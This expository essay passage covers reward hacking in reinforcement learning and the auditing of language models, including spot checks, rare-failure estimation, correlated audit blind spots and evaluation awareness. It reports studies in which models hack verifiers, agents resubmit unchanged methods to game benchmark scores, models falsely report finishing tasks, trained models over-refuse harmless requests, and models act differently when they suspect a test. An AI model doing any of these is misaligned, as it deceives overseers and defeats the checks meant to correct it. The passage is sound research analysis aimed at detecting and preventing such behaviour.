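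Knowing that some accepted reviews are wrong does not help to identify them. For any world where some accepted reviews are accurate and others are wrong, there is another where the two groups are swapped. Both worlds contain errors and produce the same record, so a monitor can't tell them apart. Each prediction it makes about a review is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them the monitor is wrong at least half the time.

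The same exchange shows why no automatic correction based only on the record is certain to work. An update that makes wrong reviews rarer without reducing accurate ones in the first world makes accurate reviews rarer without reducing wrong ones in the second. This also applies to the common practice of penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the share of hacks can change. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is K, the share changes by at most √(K/2), which is ten percentage points in either direction when K = 0.02. The penalty can keep a low rate of hacking low, but it does not favour correct work over hacks.

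These limits apply to guarantees, and a monitor can still do well on a particular task if it uses knowledge from outside the record. Anyone can see that a single opening brace does not answer a maths problem, but somebody has to consult the study to recognise a plausible invented finding.

### Correcting training with a quarter of the answers checked

Spot checks supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use them to calculate a correction that they add to each training update. They call the checks audits, although the results change the training as well as inform people.

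The correction starts with the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the probability of hacks, estimated from the hacks that the strong verifier has caught. If the strong verifier checks only a quarter of accepted outputs, each caught hack counts four times, so the estimate is right on average. The same change could also make correct outputs less likely, because both kinds of output depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues therefore use projection to remove the part of the correction that would change how quickly the overall pass rate grows. Every output that passes their weaker verifier is either correct or a hack, and every correct output passes. If the correction leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged, any reduction in hacks is therefore matched by an equal increase in correct outputs.

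They tested this on the digit-replacement task in which ordinary GRPO cut a small model's correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2% but left it with a pass rate of 99.4%. The table gives the model's correctness on new prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

| Accepted outputs checked | Correct, with projection | Correct, without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
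| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Checking a quarter took about 72 checks per run, compared with 293 for checking everything. With full checking, the projection helped the model learn faster. After five rounds, the model was correct on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts with projection and 65.6% without it. The projection did not improve the final results.

The result is impressive partly because Moya and colleagues used strong corrections, each at least as large as the GRPO update it modified. In the deterrence condition, this resembles keeping pL high when p falls. The strong verifier was also a program that compared every digit with the right answer, so d was 1 and f was 0.

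The theory requires similar conditions. The labels must be exact, the verifier must accept all correct outputs, and the checks must cover every hack that the policy produces. In practice, random checks can replace full coverage if every accepted output has some chance of selection, but a low chance makes the estimate noisy. The correction must also outweigh the pressure towards hacking throughout training. If D is the greatest strength of that pressure, λ the size of the correction and κ a measure of how effectively it reduces hacks, then the share of passing outputs that are hacks at time t is at most

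e^(−λκt) × (starting share) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second approaches D/(4λκ) rather than zero. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the formula allows up to 10% of passes to still be hacks. Doubling the correction lowers this limit to 5%.

### Where to check, and what to do with a caught hack

Li and colleagues studied which outputs to check and how to change the reward of a caught hack. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. The model could pass by defining its own test function, and a program that passed this way but failed the real tests counted as a hack. They started from a version of the model that already hacked in about a quarter of its outputs and trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 outputs per problem.

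GRPO rewards an output more strongly when few others in its group pass, because a rare pass stands further above the group's average. If k of K outputs pass and the rest receive the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

In a group of 16, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if half the group passes, 0.25 if 15 outputs pass, and zero if all 16 pass. Checking a pass can therefore prevent much more harm on a problem that the model rarely solves. Li and colleagues' method sorts the groups by their number of passes and checks every pass, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until the budget runs out.

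The reward for a caught hack matters as much. In this setting, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group contains four hacks and twelve failures. Without checks, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the strong verifier catches all four hacks and training treats them as ordinary failures, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group neither reinforces nor discourages hacking. Hacks in unchecked groups are still rewarded as passes.

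Li and colleagues instead gave caught hacks a reward as far below a failure as a pass is above it:

2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5.

This reverses the advantages to −1.68 for the hacks and +0.56 for the failures. On the scale used in the literature-review example, treating a caught hack as a failure is a penalty of 1, and reversing the reward is a penalty of 2.

The table shows how many outputs were hacks in the last ten steps of training. Ranges cover repeated runs.

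| Passing outputs checked | Reward for a caught hack | Late hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third, chosen at random | Reversed | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | Reversed | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | Reversed | 0.0–0.2% |
| The 8 groups with fewest passes at each step | Same as a failure | 46.4% |
| The 8 groups with fewest passes at each step | Reversed | 0.04% |
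| All | Same as a failure | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | Reversed | 0.0% |

Randomly checking a third of all passes did little, although the strong verifier never missed a hack and the penalty was twice the reward. One possible reason is that hacking still earned more on average than honest work on hard problems. If a pass earns 1 and the penalty is 2, a hack with a one-in-three chance of being checked earns a third on average. Honest work earns less than that on any problem the model solves less than a third of the time. Checking the groups with the fewest passes concentrates the checks on such problems, and every hack in a checked group earns −1. Li and colleagues explain the result through advantages and did not test this explanation.

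Targeted checks suppressed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Targeting also took about half as many checks as checking random groups did (1,314 to 1,385, compared with 2,451 to 2,714), because the checking budget was a fraction of all passes and the passes declined as the hacks disappeared. On new problems, models trained with random group checks hacked in 49% to 62% of their outputs, compared with 0.3% or less for models trained with targeted checks. The share of correct solutions was about the same, so the targeted checks removed the hacks without clearly making the model a better programmer.

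Even checking every pass did not reliably stop hacking when a caught hack counted as an ordinary failure, partly because a program that defines its own tests can also be correct. Such a program passes the strong verifier and keeps its full reward, which reinforces the habit behind the hacks. In the run that ended with 21.1% hacks, another 16.3% of outputs were correct programs that defined their own tests. The reversed reward almost eliminated both kinds of output.

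### What happens when checks are too few

The targeted method's success depends on the share of passes it checks. Late hacking stayed below 0.3% in both runs when a fifth of passes were checked, but was 40.2% and 45.0% when only a tenth were. At a tenth, too few groups were checked for their corrections to outweigh the rewards from unchecked hacks.

Li and colleagues tried to make up for the missing checks by lowering the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5. Hacking fell to 2.0% about halfway through the run, then rose to 10.2% by the end and 44.9% soon after they continued training. The limit on advantages explains this. In a group where every pass is a caught hack, any reward below that of a failure gives the same advantages after division by the standard deviation. In one run with a third of passes checked, a reward of −0.25 was enough to suppress hacking.

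Corrections applied after the division did work at the 10% budget. When the researchers multiplied the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1, late hacking fell to 0.04%. When they instead weighted each checked group by the inverse of its chance of selection, late hacking was 0.8%. The checks had therefore supplied enough information, but the ordinary penalty gave it too little weight. Each result comes from a single run.

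Weighting individual hacks in this way is riskier. Li and colleagues tested it on a second task, Countdown-Code, with the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can cheat by changing the target. A pass earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. With 28% of passes checked, the weighting lowers a caught hack's reward to −5.94. Suppose a group contains four hacks and four failures, and the strong verifier happens to check one of the hacks. After the division, the caught hack has an advantage of −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks each have +0.59, more than the failures' +0.17. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the random checks, the group neither encourages nor discourages hacking. In a single run, this method left late hacking at 19.1%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers omitted the division.

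Even with the omission, the model trained with randomly chosen, weighted checks solved fewer new problems than the one trained with targeted checks in all three pairs of runs, by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Checking every pass came within about two points of targeted checking, so the losses probably came from the randomness of the sparse checks.

Li and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Moya and colleagues' projected correction on this task, after the original version had ruined the policy within one step. With the adapted version, 64.8% of late outputs were hacks, compared with 15.2% without the projection. The projected correction leaves the original reward in place, so every ordinary update continues to reinforce hacks, and the correction has to counteract this. A single run of an adapted method does not refute the theorem, but it shows that the correction's success on the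 digit task, where a quarter of outputs were checked, does not automatically carry over to a larger model and another task.

A developer may be able to predict some of these failures before training. From each run's starting point, Li and colleagues added up the advantages that hacks would receive under a given method of checking. A negative total means that the first updates push against hacking overall. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the total did not show which of two methods would work better, and calculating it requires knowing which outputs are hacks.

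### When the strong verifier is wrong

The strong verifiers in these experiments were programs that compared digits, ran the real tests or checked an equation. Li and colleagues assumed their strong verifiers were reliable and did not test expensive or imperfect ones. They trained small models, started after hacking had appeared, and did not establish whether hacking would return in longer runs. If each check took an expert a day, as in the literature-review case, even their targeted runs on LeetCode would have taken more than five years of work.

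If the expert made random mistakes, the checks would still be useful, but the developer would need even more of them or an even larger penalty. Suppose the expert catches 60% of exploiting reviews and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. The condition becomes pL > 0.45, so the developer needs a little more than twice as many checks as with a perfect expert, or a penalty a little more than twice as large.

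A mistaken belief shared by the whole field does more damage. Suppose exploiting reviews now misreport studies in favor of the belief, so the expert never flags them. Suppose also that half of honest reviews contradict the belief, and the expert flags those. If a fifth of accepted reviews are checked and the penalty is 2, exploiting reviews still earn 1, but the reward for honest reviews falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The spot checks have increased the exploit's lead from 0.2 to 0.36, and more checks or a heavier penalty would increase it further.

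A better judge may not solve this problem. Gupta and Joshi distinguish verifier error, where the judge misapplies the standard, from specification error, where the standard does not describe what the developer wants. Better judges reduce only verifier error. If the expert's idea of a good review is mistaken, a grader that applied it perfectly would still reward the wrong reviews.

The number of passes in a group may also be a poor indicator of whether it contains hacks. Li and colleagues' method works best when hacks are concentrated in groups with few passes. In their runs that treated caught hacks as ordinary failures, hacking spread until more than 80% of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 outputs passed. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than random groups. A lenient grader of literature reviews could cause the same problem from the start,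 since nearly every review would pass.

Spot checks can repair a reward if their verdicts are true, they target the cases where undetected hacks gain the most, and a caught hack earns less reward than an honest failure. Better targeting and a suitable penalty can meet the last two conditions. A developer with enough money may be able to meet all three when checking whether a review reports its studies correctly. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the first condition fails because the spot checkers make the same systematic mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

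## Why can the same check be worth more as an audit?

An expert's spot checks can be too few to set a training reward but still show how often a finished model invents findings. The expert is equally skilled in both cases, but an audit only has to measure existing outputs, and the model has not been trained to pass it.

### One test, two uses

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an imagined example that Matt MacDermott used to make this argument in 2025. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend. Only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to a misaligned model's weights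 would let it pass while staying misaligned.

Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it, and discards it if it fails, then repeats this until a model passes. Of every 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those pass too. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

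odds of aligned after a pass = odds of aligned before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Suppose the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. Training can reduce the penalty by making the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. If every model ends up passing, a pass provides no information, so the chance that the model is aligned is still 10%.

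The 50% follows from the set-up, provided that each attempt is a random draw from the list and the test has the stated error rates on the models the list produces, whereas the 10% is a judgement about which changes to the weights training will find first. The penalty might also make some models aligned, which would raise the 10%. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that training won't necessarily find a nearby model that passes the test, because the rest of the training objective also has an effect. If that objective already favours misaligned models that fail the test over those that pass it ten times as strongly as the penalty favours the reverse, the penalty will change little.

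Keeping the test out of training also costs money. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion, so the average total would be $56 billion. A developer who can pay for only one run will most likely get a model that fails.

### How much the 50% depends on its assumptions

The result is much worse if working ideas are rare and the test is weak. Suppose 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that several independent tests could together be as informative as one good test. With tests this weak, a model would have to pass seven to be more likely aligned than not, and the errors of different tests of AI models are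 rarely independent.

The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. The same community produces all the ideas, and how hard alignment is affects all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that no idea on the list works, and that otherwise 20% do, so the average is still 10%. If 20% work, then of 100 models, 18 aligned and 8 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model is aligned 69% of the time. If none work, every model is misaligned, but one in ten still passes, so the developer eventually gets a pass. Retrying until a pass therefore gives an aligned model about 35% of the time, the average of 69% and zero.

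This average doesn't account for earlier failures, each of which, as the reply points out, should lower the developer's estimate of how good the ideas are. In this example, a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 34% for a pass on the sixth attempt and 19% on the eleventh. If the developer resolved to give up after five failures, 45% of the models that passed would be aligned, a higher share than if they never gave up, but about 41% of the time they would have no model to release.

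The reply mainly objects that training on a test can change both factors in Bayes' rule. It makes the test less informative, but it may also make more models aligned. In MacDermott's example, aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. If training on the test cut that ratio to three, a model that passed would be as likely to be aligned as before only if the share of aligned models rose from 10% to 25%. If training made the test useless, the share would have to rise to 50%. The reply suggests that such a rise could happen early in training, when a model is still too weak to fake a good result and its values are still forming. This is possible, and experiments that train on detectors have produced both honest and evasive models. But a developer who has trained on the only test cannot tell which kind it has.

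The reply also proposes that the developer use the test on disposable runs to learn which ideas are bad and drop them, instead of drawing ideas at random until one passes. This raises the share of aligned models without penalising any model for failing. Earlier results then influence which models the developer trains, so the attempts are no longer random draws.

### What a sample of outputs can establish

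An audit of a single model usually relies on a sample of its outputs. Suppose the expert reads 300 reviews, chosen at random from everything the finished model writes, and finds no errors. If 1% of the model's reviews had errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. After n checks with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

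This assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert detects only a fraction d of errors, the sample directly limits only the rate of detectable errors, and the limit on all errors becomes 3/(nd). With a detection rate of 10%, 300 clean readings show only that fewer than about 10% of reviews have errors. The detection rate must also match the kind of error. If the expert catches 90% of invented studies but only 10% of overstated results, the same 300 readings give an upper limit of about 1.1% of reviews for invented studies and 10% for overstated results. Errors that the expert never recognises could be in every review. An audit does not remove the blind spots that make fuzzy tasks hard to supervise, but it avoids training a model to exploit them.

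Known error rates do less damage, because the developer can correct for them. If a share x of the reviews is bad, and the check flags bad reviews at rate d and sound ones at rate f, then

share flagged = dx + f(1 − x), so x = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

The grader in the first example of this kind caught 60% of bad reviews and wrongly failed 2% of sound ones. It failed 78 of 1,000 reviews. The formula therefore estimates the share of bad reviews as (0.078 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02) = 10%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. This matches the true share. So a check that misses 40% of bad reviews can still give a fairly good estimate of how many there are.

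The correction works only if d and f still describe the outputs in the sample. A reward differs from an audit here because it is applied to outputs that training has not produced yet, and its errors influence what those outputs will be. In the example where a rare exploit takes over, 94% of accepted reviews were good at the start and 4% at the end. An expert who read 300 randomly chosen accepted reviews would find about 18 with invented findings at the start and about 288 at the end. Both audits would be accurate, and the second would stop the release.

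Neither audit requires more reading when the model writes more. Three hundred clean checks put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, whether the model has written a thousand reviews or a hundred million. Spot checks for a reward have to cover a certain fraction of the outputs, so the number of checks grows with the length of training.

An audit before training gives little evidence about whether a reward is safe. Suppose one review in a million exploits the grader. A sample of 300 would almost certainly contain no exploits, and the developer would be right to conclude that they make up less than 1% of the output. In the same example, training could still make that exploit as common as honest work by about t = 61.

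### Why rare, severe failures escape

A 1% limit is reassuring when the failure is a misquoted sample size, but not when it is a review that reports a lethal dose of a drug as safe. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that N independent samples contain on average Np examples of a failure with probability p. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in ten million outputs, a developer would need about 30 million clean checks, each made by a checker that would recognise the failure.

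The largest published audits fall well short of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates a new model's behaviour. They take past conversations with an earlier model, remove the earlier model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues divide the problem of coverage into sample size and audit sensitivity, which correspond to n and d above. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, they set a threshold of about 3 in 100,000, above which they expected to detect any new kind of misaligned behaviour.

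OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the study analysed about 1.3 million conversations and could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would occur about a hundred times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the more general point that a behaviour can be unlikely on any single query and still be very likely to occur at least once across many queries.

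More samples do not help if they come from the wrong population. OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for this purpose. But the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would cause a similar mismatch.

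Some methods can estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer samples by making the failures more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then weights each sampled answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it, relative to the unsafe version. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including such an answer.

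Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They generate artificial prompts from random numbers, keep the share that produced the most severe responses, create variations on those prompts, and repeat. They then multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of the last batch that fails. If two stages each keep the worst tenth and 30% of the last batch fails, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. This took as few as 200 evaluations, but the failures studied were extremely long and repetitive responses, which a program can measure on a scale. The estimates also apply to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Neither method helps with a failure that the developer's check cannot recognise.

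### Selection lies between a reward and an audit

Keeping the best of n outputs doesn't change the model's weights, but the grader's errors still affect which output is kept. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each output is improbable, as with long texts, because the n candidates then rarely include duplicates. If the model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is.

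Selecting the highest-scoring of n outputs is milder than training because it makes exploits at most n times more common. The selected output can be an exploit only if at least one of the n candidates is. If one review in 10,000 exploits the grader, keeping the best of five raises the rate to at most one in 2,000, while training on the same grader could raise it to almost every review. Selection offers much less protection when exploits are already common. If 20% of reviews exploit the grader and always get the top score, the best of five is an exploit 67% of the time.

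The same limit applies to a developer who trains n models independently and releases the one with the best test score. In practice, developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, which can cause much more overfitting.

Suppose 150 models guess at random on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 59% by luck. Suppose the developer then looks at all 150 scores, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote. The combined answers will score about 75% on the same test, but they will still be right only half the time on new questions. No model had access to the answer key, but the scores alone gave the developer enough information about it to raise the combined score.

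Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works on one set of data and can query a second, hidden set only through an algorithm that compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the algorithm returns the result from the first set, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden one. If they disagree, it returns the hidden result with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. This lets the analyst ask many more questions before the hidden set stops being useful. The method works only if both sets come from the same source and each question has a numerical answer, so it is hard to apply to an open-ended audit of a language model.

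Overfitting of this kind has often been milder in practice than in the worst case. Researchers had spent years comparing image-recognition models on the same ImageNet test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones, and improvements on the old test corresponded to slightly larger improvements on the new one. If repeated testing had caused the drop, the most recent and highest-scoring models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

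### AI agents that search for high safety scores

AI agents can try new training methods much faster than the people who built those image classifiers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure in a small open model. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes with each, and saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks. They shared the results and used them to choose the next method.

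The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not see the test questions, so the benchmarks influenced the small model only through the choice of method. The researchers also kept other tests hidden from the agents:

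| Test | Influence on the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The agents saw every score and tried to raise it | Improved for all ten failures |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | Hidden from the agents; the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten |
| Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model | None | The chosen method beat the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation |

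The gains also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that selecting methods on several benchmarks can produce real improvements. The evidence is narrower than the word "unseen" suggests, because the hidden tests covered the same ten failures. The online version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that some held-out benchmarks were other parts of a benchmark the agents had optimised. For power-seeking, for example, the agents worked on one set of text-adventure games, and the held-out test used different games from the same collection.

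Selection on a single benchmark produced the opposite result. One team saw scores only for Open Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each optimised one benchmark of resistance to disguised harmful requests. Each team improved its own benchmark, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero. Methods could improve a single benchmark by fitting its format, but few of those methods could improve several different benchmarks at once.

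For two failures, the researchers also used Petri to audit methods from different points in the agents' ranking. They scored behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

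Nearly all the improvement on the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Beyond that, benchmark scores kept rising but audit scores barely changed, as one would expect if the later benchmark gains came increasingly from luck and from features peculiar to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, and that four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow progress.

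Luck contributed to the benchmark scores, because the winning score was the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. Some agents learned to exploit this. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its ranking, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

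The tests for side effects were weaker than the safety tests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

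In later runs the agents optimised for Petri's scores directly, and the scores became easier to raise in unwanted ways. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed all their checks scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 made the model refuse too much. The researchers had expected this shortcut and measured it separately, but they would have counted a shortcut they had not expected as an improvement in safety.

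They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. In the experiments on small models, no search had targeted Petri, so a good score counted as evidence from an audit. Here the agent searched directly for a better Petri score, and 65% was the best it found, so a different audit would be needed to show how much safer the model had become.

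## What can make an audit misleading?

A check can give a wrong answer even if it was never used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on the literature-review grader until 95% of the model's reviews contain invented findings, and then audits the model with a different grader that also cannot recognise invented findings. Nearly every review passes, because the training reward had taught the model to make errors that both graders miss.

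### Auditors with the same blind spots

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen to a whole programme of safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study the next generation of agents and help people write an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming and do not sabotage the work, but argue that the assessment could still be catastrophically wrong, either because findings contain errors that nobody notices or because people combine sound findings badly.

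On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, unnoticed errors build up because training on human approval favours the errors that reviewers miss. Even without training, a single round of review leaves mostly errors of this kind. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 misquoted numbers, which a reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 50 unjustified inferences, which a reviewer catches 10% of the time. The reviewer finds half of the 100 errors. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are unjustified inferences, so a second reviewer with the same skills would find only about nine, and the detection rate would fall from 50% to 18%.

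Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Agents can make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. Once agents also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure affects every study that optimises for it.

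Later experiments may expose such errors only after an overly favourable assessment has led to the release of a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues report, as evidence that current models already produce misleading work, that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reports finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the claim about undetected errors rests mostly on the argument about selection. Nobody has measured how common undetected errors are in safety research.

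Combining evidence can mislead even when every individual study is sound. In MacDermott's example, one model in ten is aligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If a model passes two audits with these error rates, the chance that it is aligned depends on how many misaligned models have a fault that neither audit can detect. The table assumes that all other errors are independent.

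| Misaligned models that neither audit can catch | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 8% | 53% |
| 10% | 47% |

In the last row, the additional pass slightly lowers the probability that the model is aligned, because every misaligned model that passed one audit also passes the other, while a tenth of the aligned models fail it. Someone who assumed the audits were independent would report 90% in all four cases. Testing each audit separately would not reveal this mistake, because each audit's error rates are the same in every row. The developer would have to run both audits on the same models with known faults and count how often both miss the fault.

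Audits can share blind spots when AI auditors have the same weights, training data or reward model, when human reviewers have the same biases, or when studies rely on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the correlations between errors can also change suddenly. For example, if several studies assume that models cannot manipulate their own training, they all fail together when a new model learns to do so.

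One remedy is to base the assessment on fewer, more informative studies, although the developer then has to trust whoever selects them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check the new studies closely. They also propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them. Methods such as debate, which break a hard question into easier ones, do not yet solve the problem because they lack a good way to recombine uncertain, correlated answers.

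### A model that recognises the test

An audit can also mislead when the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation.

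This figure shows that the test did not pass for ordinary use. It does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved any differently as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness of a test from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in one. Let w be the share of audit runs in which the model acts as it would in a test, b_test its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b_real its rate otherwise. The audit then measures

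measured rate = w × b_test + (1 − w) × b_real.

If the two rates are equal, the audit is accurate however often the model suspects a test.

Two Anthropic models show how much this can vary. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested both on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Suppose the rates without and with the line are b_real and b_test respectively, and w is 96% for both models. An audit would then estimate that Fable 5.2 cheats about 8% of the time instead of 34%, while its estimate for Fable 5.1 would be only about four points too low. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. It may also understate the effect,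 because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model look safer. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a false purpose substantially worsened them. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice.

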